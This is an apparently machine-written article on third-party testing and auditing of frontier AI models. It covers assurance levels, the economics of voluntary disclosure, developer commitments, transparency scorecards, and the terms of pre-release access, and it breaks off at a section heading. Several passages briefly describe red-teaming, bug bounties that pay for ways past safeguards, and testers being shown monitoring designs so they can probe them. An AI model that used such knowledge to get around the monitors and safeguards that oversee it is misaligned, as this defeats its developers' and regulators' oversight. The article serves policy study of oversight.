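# Voluntary and compelled third-party testing of AI models

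## What third-party testing is, and what makes it voluntary or compelled

Third-party testing of an AI model is an examination of the model by an organisation that did not build it, is not buying it and has no stake in the result. People also use the phrase for examinations of how the company behind the model guards its systems, how it decides to release them and whether it keeps its promises. Non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research do this work, as do commercial assurance firms and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They mostly examine frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

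For years, outsiders could test a developer's models only if the developer chose to let them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the field as of December 2025, found that participation was voluntary, that a few developers accounted for most of it, and that the terms were usually set out in confidential contracts. Governments have since begun to ask for outside scrutiny, and in some places to require it. The words "audit" and "voluntary" each have very different meanings across these requests.

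### One release, three examiners

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is good at writing software. The developer's safety team gives the model a few hundred hacking tasks and counts how many it completes. A bank that wants to use the model for its help desk also tests it, mostly to see whether customers get correct answers. An outside laboratory gets early access and tests the model on its own set of hacking tasks.

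All three are carrying out evaluations. An evaluation is any activity that measures what a model can do or how it behaves, whoever performs it. The three differ in their interest in the result, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, names each position. The developer's evaluation is first-party. The bank's is second-party because the bank has a user's interest in the product. It has good reason to be strict about wrong answers, but little reason to check whether the model helps a stranger break into a hospital. The laboratory's evaluation is third-party because the laboratory is independent of the developer and has no use for the product itself.

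A consultant whom the developer hires and controls still does first-party work under this vocabulary. ISO/IEC also list regulators that protect consumers among the possible second parties, because they represent users. On that reading, UK AISI and CAISI might not be third parties. Brundage and colleagues count them as third parties, which is sensible as long as the agency only tests. That label fits less well when the same government also wants to use the models.

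Verification means confirming a specific claim. For example, if the developer has announced that the model completed only 4% of the hacking tasks, the laboratory can rerun them to check that figure. Assessment covers evaluation, verification or both. An audit is narrower. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines evidence to determine whether claims are true or a company meets a standard. ISO/IEC add that someone must fix the requirements before an audit begins, so that the auditor knows what information to collect. An open-ended search for dangerous behaviour is therefore not by itself an audit, though it may be very useful.

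The requirements come from an evaluation standard, a written statement of what to test, how to test it, and what counts as passing. A standard does not bind anyone on its own. ANSI (2022), the American standards institute, explains that in world trade law a standard is a document "with which compliance is not mandatory", and the mandatory kind is called a "technical regulation". Much of the argument over AI testing is about whether and how to turn standards into regulations.

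If the model passes, the laboratory may issue a certificate, which is a third party's statement that the model meets the standard. If the developer makes that statement itself, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. Accreditation is an authoritative body's statement that the laboratory is competent and impartial. A certificate normally shows only whether a model meets the standard, while a rating places several developers or models on one scale so that readers can compare them. A rating body that works from public documents can grade a company that never agreed to take part.

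### Testing a model and auditing a company

The laboratory in the example has learned something about one model but much less about the company. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a part as if it stood for the whole, and they describe four ways of making this mistake.

An auditor may examine a company's main product but not a riskier internal version, or one with fewer safeguards for a particular customer. The company may later give the same model a new tool or loosen a filter, so that the finding no longer describes what customers use. A system may also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe separately. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still help with it, piece by piece, inside software that chains many steps. And a company may defend its public service well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the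 trained model) where a thief can copy them and run the model without safeguards.

For these reasons, the paper recommends that auditors examine three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and governance, meaning who makes decisions and under which incentives. At the end of 2025, however, most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer, and most assessments were one-off measurements of a model's capabilities. A law that requires "independent testing of the model" therefore calls for different work, by different people, than a law that requires "an independent audit of the developer."

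Third-party assessments also differ in the standard they apply. Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a protocol for finding and reducing catastrophic risks from their models. For example, a company might commit in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a set threshold. In a compliance audit, the third party checks whether the company ran the test and respected the threshold. In an adequacy assessment, the third party judges whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the safeguards are good enough, regardless of what the framework requires.

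A company with a weak framework can pass a compliance audit perfectly, and can even improve its chances by promising less. Adequacy assessments avoid this problem, but they rely on the assessor's judgement where a compliance audit relies on a written requirement, so two competent assessors may disagree. Financial auditors mostly avoid this difficulty because accounting rules are old and detailed. Frontier AI has few settled rules about how much risk is acceptable, so a legislature that wants a predictable duty will tend to prefer compliance audits, while one that worries mainly about catastrophe has reason to ask for adequacy assessments. Brundage and colleagues want some of both, with auditors checking a company against its own policies as well as regulations and the industry's best practice.

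### How much an audit can establish

Two audits with the same scope can deserve very different degrees of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this difference. Each level indicates what a reader must still take on faith after the audit.

| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor still assumes | Cost and readiness (January 2026 estimates) |
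|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents and interviews | That the company's statements about itself are largely true | $300,000–600,000; feasible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial view inside several systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of release decisions; interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | About $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
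| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody holds an evasion technique, or a break in well-studied cryptography, unknown to the system's designers | Possibly several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

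In the paper's sample conclusions, an auditor who has spent three weeks at AAL-1 might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The system might still be able to do so when a more skilled tester asks. At AAL-2, the auditor has rerun a sample of the company's own tests and can confirm that staff followed the release procedure for this model. At AAL-3, the auditor has tracked how the company uses its processors and can rule out a large secret training run. AAL-4 is for readers of the audit who expect the company to cheat whenever it can. Its logic comes from arms control, and according to the paper, verifying an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might require it.

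They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which might include, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They decline to say who should face the two highest levels, which they think nobody could yet carry out.

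The paper concedes that work at the lowest level, AAL-1, would not count as an audit under the standards of some other fields, and it names METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as one of the first examples to reach even that level. By the paper's own account, its cost figures are loose guesses. Several of its 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems and would gain from a larger market. The scheme's value does not depend much on these points, because it requires anyone who announces an audit to state what the auditor saw and what the auditor took on trust.

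The levels also affect whether an audit can rely on the developer's invitation. A developer can invite an auditor to work at AAL-1 or AAL-2. At AAL-3, the auditor needs authority to look anywhere for years, and according to the paper, someone other than the company must pay. A company could agree to those terms voluntarily, but it could also withdraw its agreement later, most likely when the auditor finds a problem.

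### From invitation to licence

The simplest way to judge how far an arrangement compels a developer is to ask what the developer loses by refusing. The seven arrangements below are ordered roughly from least to most legal force.

1. Private invitation. The developer asks an assessor in and has a large say over the timing, the scope and what the public hears. If it invites nobody, it forgoes the findings and some credibility. Outsiders may never learn that it declined.

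2. Public pledge. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits. President Trump described it as "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported no enforcement mechanism. A company that stays out loses standing beside its rivals. One that signs can still do very little, since the text does not define who may assess or what independence requires, as Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, but the gap is real: two companies could keep the same promise with reviews of wildly unequal rigour.

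3. Condition of a contract. A customer, an insurer or a government purchasing office demands an audit before it will deal. The developer that refuses loses that sale or that cover and remains free to sell to everyone else. For a company that depends on one large buyer, this can hurt more than a fine.

4. Safe harbour. The law protects developers that meet a standard, for instance by giving them a defence in court, and leaves them free to ignore it. Some proposals would have the government license private assessors, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs), to decide who qualifies. A developer that declines breaks no law but meets any lawsuit without the shield.

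5. Duty to comply or explain. The developer must follow the standard or give its reasons for departing from it. Britain has long applied this rule to the governance of listed companies. What the refuser loses is the option of silence, because its reasons are now in writing where investors or officials can attack them.

6. Duty to be audited. Refusal is an offence or a civil breach, and brings a penalty. American public companies live under such a duty for their accounts, with a dedicated board to oversee the auditors. Even so, a company under an audit duty may be free to choose its auditor, pay the bill and keep selling while the work goes on.

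7. Licence before release. Without approval there is no lawful product. The United States made approval compulsory for new medicines after a toxic preparation of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. A developer that refuses this kind of review loses the whole market, and one that accepts it loses time.

Testing can be compelled in some respects and voluntary in others, but the list treats compulsion as a single quantity. A developer may have to undergo an audit but be free to choose who conducts it, what it covers and how much of the report to publish. Such an audit can reveal less than a voluntary one in which the assessor decides what to examine and publish.

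### Two schemes that are hard to place

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it is tied to a binding law, the AI Act. A developer that declines to sign must still meet the Act's duties, and must show the European Commission another adequate way of doing so. The code therefore works like a comply-or-explain rule, even though signing it looks like a public pledge. A developer that refuses faces more paperwork, less certainty and closer questioning, but not a ban.

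In 2012 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that American rules for "dolphin-safe" tuna labels were mandatory, although shops could lawfully sell tuna without the label, because the rules left sellers no other way to call their tuna dolphin-safe. If the test is whether another lawful route exists, the European code is voluntary, provided that the Commission accepts alternatives in practice.

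In the United States, by contrast, developers have no binding duty to agree to testing, but they face considerable pressure to do so. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before other selected partners receive them. The order expressly authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can decline without legal consequence.

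Ropes & Gray, a law firm advising companies on the order, still expects declining to harm a company. If its peers take part, the company may face informal pressure and damage to its reputation. Widely adopted voluntary frameworks also tend to become the standard of care, the level of caution that a court expects of a reasonable company. A developer that had ignored such a framework would then have to justify that choice after an accident. It would also lose its say in which partners receive early access through the framework, which has commercial consequences. The firm made these forecasts soon after the signing and names no company that has been harmed in these ways.

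Outsiders could not easily check either. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary as an open question. The administration finalised the framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The review's legal form places it with private invitations. If courts or government buyers come to expect participation, it will work more like a safe harbour or a condition of a contract, even if no law is passed to make it one.

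## Why a developer might accept outside testing without being made to

A developer that may lawfully refuse outside testing can still lose by refusing, because customers may draw conclusions from the refusal. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) makes this argument for ordinary goods, using the example of a merchant who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the merchant has counted them. The merchant may keep quiet or make a vague claim such as "at least six", but may not lie. A merchant with seven apples would earn more by claiming "at least seven", so buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six. They take silence to mean an empty box. The merchant can therefore do no better than state the true number.

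Grossman deliberately chose a hard case, a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again and who has the most to gain from misleading. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who holds several facts about a product and decides which to show. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", assuming that he withholds a fact only if it is very unfavourable, so his best reply is to show everything.

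In a market with many sellers, the best one discloses its quality to set itself apart. The rest then look worse on average, which gives the next best a reason to disclose too. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked fully for AI, governments would have little need to compel testing.

### Five developers and one test

Suppose five developers sell similar models. If buyers knew how safe each model was, they would pay 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 for them. Without an outside test they cannot tell the models apart, so they pay every silent developer the average value of the silent developers' models. While nobody tests, each developer receives 60. If the test is free, any developer whose model is worth more than the average gains by taking it and disclosing the result. Each disclosure lowers the average for the developers who are still silent, until only the worst one is silent and buyers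 know its model is worth 20. Grossman's buyers reach the same conclusion, but they assume the worst about silent sellers from the start.

With a test that costs 15, the process stops earlier.

| Round | Developers still silent | Price buyers pay a silent developer | Who gains by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 100 (keeps 85) and 80 (keeps 65) |
| 2 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 (keeps 45) |
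| 3 | 20, 40 | 30 | Nobody: 40 would keep 25, and 20 would keep 5 |

The two worst developers don't test, and the worst receives 30 for a model worth 20. The middle developer received 60 when nobody tested, but now keeps 45 after paying for the test. It tests only because its better rivals have, which lowered what it would receive without a test to 40.

Buyers pay the five developers 300 in total both before and after, but three of the developers have spent 45 between them on tests, so the group would have been better off if nobody had started testing. Developers may also hold back for fear of frightening buyers. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research that followed the 1981 papers, gives the example of cigarette makers. None wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own cigarettes were less harmful, because the news would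 have reduced demand for all cigarettes. An AI developer with the safest model on some alarming measure might hesitate for the same reason.

If the test costs 55, no developer will volunteer first. The best developer would keep 45 after paying for the test, but already receives 60 by saying nothing. In this market, the first test is profitable only if it costs less than 40, the difference between the best developer's worth and the average.

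Whether a developer tests also depends on what buyers expect. If testing costs 45, the best developer keeps 55 after a test. When buyers expect no one to test, they pay 60 for an untested model, the average of all five, so the best developer does not test. If buyers come to expect a test from the best developer, they will pay only 50 for an untested model, the average of the other four, and the best developer does better by testing. Once buyers expect testing, it can therefore continue at a cost that would have kept it from starting.

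A real test takes staff time and computing, may delay the release and could expose secrets, and the developer may also have to pay the assessor's fee. These burdens all grow with the depth of the test, so buyers' suspicion of developers who stay silent is more likely to produce light tests than deep ones. Dranove and Jin also mention that a seller with a good result today may fear having to publish a worse one later. This fear is reasonable for frontier developers, because they release new models every few months.

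### Whether AI buyers behave this way

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind full unravelling, many of them strong. Some are about sellers, who must know their own quality and compete in a particular way, but the ones that matter most for AI are about buyers.

Buyers must know that a developer has a result to show. Milgrom assumes they can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Customers of AI developers usually cannot check this, because developers often arrange outside tests under confidential contracts and nobody announces the tests that did not take place. *Certification Design with Common Values* recounts a 1985 result by the economist Ronald Dye, who showed that if some sellers have no information about their own quality, sellers with unfavorable information can hide among them.

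If the test is free for the five developers, but each has only an even chance of holding a result and buyers cannot tell who holds one, the developers worth 60, 80 and 100 publish when they can. Those worth 20 and 40 never do. Buyers value a silent developer at about 51, because some silent developers are good ones with nothing to publish. Inconclusive tests have a similar effect. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller who knows that a product is poor keeps quiet, and buyers cannot tell this seller from one whose test was inconclusive. A silent AI developer can plausibly claim that its tests were inconclusive, because small changes in a prompt can change a model's score.

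Buyers who could infer the worst from a developer's silence often don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) describe a simple laboratory game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players trusted silence too much unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses about the hidden information. On average, the informed players predicted this trust accurately, and those who expected more of it withheld more. Buyers of frontier models seldom get such feedback, because the disasters that the tests are meant to prevent are rare.

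Buyers must also be able to understand the result. Grossman set aside cases where the truth is too hard to explain, such as a doctor who would have to put a patient through four years of medical school to convey the value of some research on ulcers. A report on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen poses a similar problem. Milgrom showed that when buyers can absorb only a few facts, a seller with many facts reports the most favourable few, and buyers can infer only that the rest are no better. A developer summarising fifty test results on one page is in the same position as that seller.

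In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people use information about the quality of AI systems. Participants worked through three kinds of task and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them of low quality. Showing only each system's accuracy score, not its data-quality score, helped people avoid bad systems enough to offset a doubling in their number. When participants saw both scores in a market full of bad systems, they avoided the bad ones but handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Simple labels can therefore help, but giving people more information did not make them use it as the theory requires. Participants were also judging whether a system would be useful to them, which is easier than judging whether it is dangerous to others.

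### Harm that buyers do not pay to avoid

People will pay to avoid some AI risks. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) used a choice experiment to estimate the value of different features of AI assistants. Respondents would pay $11.20 a month to keep humans from reviewing their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their data out of training. Price was still the main reason for 38% of choices. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), another experiment, users of personalised AI paid more than theory predicted for a label that guaranteed against data leaks. For risks like these, a developer can use a good result from outside testing as a selling point.

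All of these harms fall on the buyer. But the bank from the earlier example loses nothing if a model helps a stranger break into a hospital. If the five developers differed greatly on that risk and on nothing else, buyers would pay all five the same price, even with perfect information. No developer could raise its price by testing, so unravelling would not start if testing cost anything at all. A business customer may worry a little about scandal, or about losing the service if a regulator shuts it down, but these worries reflect only a small part of the harm to the hospital's patients.

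For frontier AI, the most serious weakness of the disclosure argument is that the risks that most concern governments, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, fall mainly on people who are not customers. Better labels and better-informed buyers would not fix this.

The market may reward safety too little even where the customer bears the harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run a chatbot. The provider decides how much to spend on safety. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, adds its own safety training and competes for customers. A safer model saves the firms money on accidents, but they keep part of that saving when they negotiate the fee. Because the provider pays the whole cost of its safety work and collects only part of the benefit,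 it may invest too little. Tsoy models everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. The shortfall is probably larger for catastrophic risks, because most of the people at risk never bargain with the provider.

### How much a certifier reveals

In Grossman's example, a doctor could claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but a patient could not check the claim. An AI developer's statement that its model is safe is no easier to check. Brundage and colleagues warn that careless developers make similar claims to careful ones while spending less on safety work. An outside assessor can show buyers which developers are careful if it publishes informative results and buyers trust it, which depends partly on who pays it. A profit-seeking assessor may prefer not to publish such results.

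*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that learns a seller's quality and chooses what to tell buyers. In a range of settings, a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose a single certifier can test the five developers at no cost to itself and charges them all the same fee. If it publishes exact scores, it can earn at most 90, by charging 30 to each of the best three. The developer worth 60 is just willing to pay, because it is left with 30 whether or not it is tested. Now suppose the certifier publishes only whether a developer passed, and sets a standard low enough for all five to meet. Buyers pay 60 for any certified model and assume that a developer without the certificate must be the worst, worth 20.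 Each developer will therefore pay up to 40 for the certificate, and the certifier earns 200, although buyers learn nothing about which model is safer.

Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, though it lets developers choose their examiner. The result applies best to commercial firms that sell certificates. UK AISI, CAISI and the non-profit testers have less reason to maximise fees, but they still depend on developers for access and may accept limits on what they publish in order to keep it.

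Developers may prefer coarse results even without pressure from a certifier. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that when sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard. American appliance labels fit this pattern. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives exact energy use and expected cost (*Coarse Grades*). Voluntary AI testing will probably produce many announcements that a model passed, but few scores that let customers rank it against its rivals.

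### Finding faults and borrowing expertise

A developer can also want outside testing for what it learns, regardless of what buyers think. A fault costs less to fix before release than after an accident, and outsiders find faults that insiders miss. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers then corrected. They also report that safety teams inside companies face pressure to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. An executive who wants an honest assessment therefore has good reason to ask testers outside the company.

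The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes what developers want from outside testers in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Testers can confirm a developer's own tests, try different methods, and supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum says that outsiders who repeat a company's tests often find subtle problems, such as mistakes in the original set-up or scores that depend on the exact wording of a prompt.

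Outside expertise matters most in specialised or classified fields. A software company may employ good biologists and still be unable to judge whether an answer would help a weapons programme, because the relevant knowledge is secret. Government testers can have that knowledge. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also notes that thousands of people are willing to probe models for risks, far more than any company could hire, and that they come from more varied backgrounds than the developers' staff.

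The evidence for these technical motives is fairly good, because developers have acted on what testers found. But the motives support only a limited kind of testing. A developer gets the full benefit of learning about a fault from a private report, so it has no technical reason to publish. It can get much of that benefit from a consultant it hires and controls. It also has reason to steer testers towards areas where it feels ignorant and away from decisions it has already made. The Forum recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate" and stresses that repeating tests takes substantial time and computing power. It adds that differences in method make results hard to compare, which matters much more to a customer choosing between developers than to a developer looking for faults.

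### Reassuring customers and investors

Business customers resemble the buyers in the economic models more than consumers do, because they sign large contracts and some employ people who can read a technical report. Brundage and colleagues argue that a credible audit would spare each customer from investigating a model alone, which would most help customers without AI specialists. Investors face a similar problem, since they lose money if a hidden fault leads to lawsuits or a withdrawn product. Insurers, public purchasers and courts may also reward developers who accept outside testing.

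Other industries give this argument some support. Dranove and Jin describe the American fire underwriters' electrical bureau, founded in 1894, which tested electrical devices for a fee and gave makers of good ones a way to stand out. Buyers, however, had a strong reason to look for the bureau's mark, because faulty wiring could burn down their own houses.

In AI, the best sign of a reputational motive is in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's behaviour and risks. Brundage and colleagues note that these often cite outside tests, some of which drew on non-public information. Developers presumably cite the tests because they expect them to impress readers. It is much less clear whether the citations win contracts or lower the cost of capital, and the case for a commercial advantage still rests largely on comparison with other industries. Outside testing is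 concentrated among a few developers, which could be because unravelling stopped early, but could also be because a few companies care more about safety or find the testers more useful.

### Forestalling stricter rules

A developer may also accept testing in the hope that legislators will see less need for a law or write a milder one. Brundage and colleagues describe early norms about access, evaluation and disclosure as a form of "soft law" that shapes what later, more formal oversight "can realistically demand". A company that helps set those norms can get officials used to a scope, timetable and degree of secrecy that suit the company. But it may also show that deeper access is practical, which would make a stricter law easier to write.

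There is little direct evidence that AI developers accept outside testing to avoid legislation, partly because a company has little to gain by admitting it. The six companies that signed the White House commitment in September 2026 may have hoped to avoid legislation, but they could equally have signed to stay on good terms with the administration.

Testing to avoid regulation also creates a free-rider problem. If voluntary testing holds off a law, developers that refuse testing avoid the law too. Each developer would therefore rather let its rivals pay for testing, and a careful developer that already pays may come to prefer a law that requires it of everyone. A developer that tests to avoid regulation only needs to satisfy legislators, who may know less about the models than its business customers do. It also has less reason to continue once a law becomes less likely.

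## What developers have done when testing was optional

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that outsiders would help test their most powerful models. Eight more companies made the same promise that September, and Apple did in July 2024. No law required the promise, and breaking it carried no penalty. Developers' conduct since then therefore shows how much outside testing they accept when they can refuse.

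### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The first of the eight White House commitments was to carry out "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails or what harm it could do. The companies agreed to examine areas including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, hacking, and risks to society and national security.

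The July text of the promise covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). It therefore didn't cover a model that only matched those of rival companies. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. Neither version covered smaller, cheaper models or set a minimum amount of time or access for outside testers. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

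At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies promised to write safety frameworks, which the 2023 White House commitments had not included. Their promise on outside testing was weaker than the 2023 promise to do external red-teaming. Under the Seoul commitments, risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", and possible evaluators included "independent third-party evaluators" and the company's home government. Because companies could judge when considering external results was appropriate, one that never invited an outside tester could plausibly claim to have kept its promise.

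### What the scorecards found

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents that the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two team members scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on about 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

On average, the companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI led with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming across all the risks in the commitment. Half of the signatories earned nothing for rewarding outsiders who report faults, and eleven earned nothing for protecting their model weights.

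A missing point may mean that a company did nothing, or only that it published nothing, and most of the commitments didn't require publication. A high score can also mislead. The companies averaged 92% on watermarking, their best result, partly because those that made no images or audio received the points anyway. The scores also don't establish whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better.

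A more recent scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), relies more on expert judgement. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. It collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026 and sent each a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in up to six areas, weighting the 37 indicators as they saw fit. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

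One of the six areas, risk assessment, includes outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ in this area, the highest grade any company got. The institute found no mention of an independent review of the developer's own safety evaluations for any of the nine companies' flagship models. Outsiders had run their own tests on several of these models, but apparently nobody had checked the developers' tests and conclusions.

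The institute acknowledges that it had to assume official reports were truthful, and that it often couldn't tell a secretive company from a careless one. The grades also partly reflect its views on policy. One indicator, for example, is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The grades are therefore a rough guide to how good a company's testing is. The evidence on each company is still valuable, because much of it comes from survey answers that companies had not published elsewhere.

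The same index records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. The pledges concerned pausing rather than testing, but the changes show that a company can revise a voluntary promise just when keeping it becomes expensive.

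*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of an annual study by academic researchers, gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. It measures only disclosure, so a company could score well by fully describing weak safety tests. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, which also notes that the researchers had changed the questions, so the change may account for part of the fall. Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports and the researchers wrote the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*.

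These scores are still useful evidence on whether staying silent harms a developer. If unravelling worked fully, the scores would cluster near the top, but they are widely spread. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little incentive to reach the top.

### What testers could see before a release

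Government institutes gained access through voluntary agreements. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum that let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) examine their models directly for risks. Wang and colleagues gave only these two of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments a point for sharing non-public information with government. All 16 belonged to the institute's consortium, but the researchers found no evidence that companies used it to share such information.

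The Future of Life Institute's survey and its summary of the companies' system cards, which cover models released in late 2025 and the first half of 2026, provide the fullest public account of developers' terms for testers.

| Developer and model | Outside testers named | Time and access before release | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Time not stated. Unreleased versions, including the model's full written reasoning | UK AISI may publish after company review and possible redaction |
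| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Up to three weeks. Versions without safety training or filters | Pre-release findings need OpenAI's approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Up to three weeks. Safety filters off | Google publishes a summary and has the final say |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others | Time not stated. Versions without safety training or filters | Not stated |
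| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None in the system card | Not stated | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None; the company said it had commissioned no such tests | None | None |
| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | No public mention | Not stated | Not stated |

Among the developers of these models, only GLM-5's confirmed that it had arranged no outside testing before release. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral may have arranged some without saying so. Outsiders can still test some of these models after release, as CAISI has done with Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

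The developers that did invite testers gave them much more access than customers get. OpenAI and Meta gave some testers "helpful-only" versions of their models, which do not refuse requests. A model with safety training may refuse to explain how to make a pathogen even if it is able to, so a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what the model can do. OpenAI also let testers who needed it read the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI showed UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards and the design of its monitoring system, which makes it much easier to look for ways around them.

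No outside tester of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro had continuous access for more than three weeks. Both developers also capped testers' queries, though at higher limits than for ordinary customers. Three weeks is at the short end of what Brundage and colleagues expect for even their lowest assurance level, so failing to find a danger in that time is weak evidence that there is none.

The developer usually sets these limits and the scope of the testing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". If a developer asks a tester to examine only biology and hacking, even an excellent tester probably won't report whether the model deceives its users.

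Even a broad test may come too late for some risks if it ends just before public release, because a model that writes code on a company's own systems can do damage there before any customer sees it. OpenAI reported that outside testers of GPT-5.5 finished after its own staff were already using the model widely. Meta reported that its outside tests ended before broad internal use, while Anthropic and Google did not say whether theirs did.

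OpenAI restricts what outside testers can publish. Testers must keep pre-release results confidential unless OpenAI approves their publication, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system card. Once the model is public, testers may run new tests on it and publish the results without permission. But the public version has safeguards in place, so testers may be unable to repeat the most revealing parts of their earlier work. Some findings also stay private because the tester prefers it, as with certain government tests.

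OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay testers or offer to, and both say that payment never depends on the result. CAISI, UK AISI and METR had no financial ties to OpenAI, though they relied on it for access.

Some developers also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each serious fault they find. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get GPT-5.5 to answer five dangerous biology questions with a single method. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new way past its safeguards that works across many requests. Both companies make participants sign confidentiality agreements, so the public may never learn what participants found. xAI's programme covers ordinary security flaws but excludes the behaviour of its models. The institute found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

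### Outside reviewers inside the company

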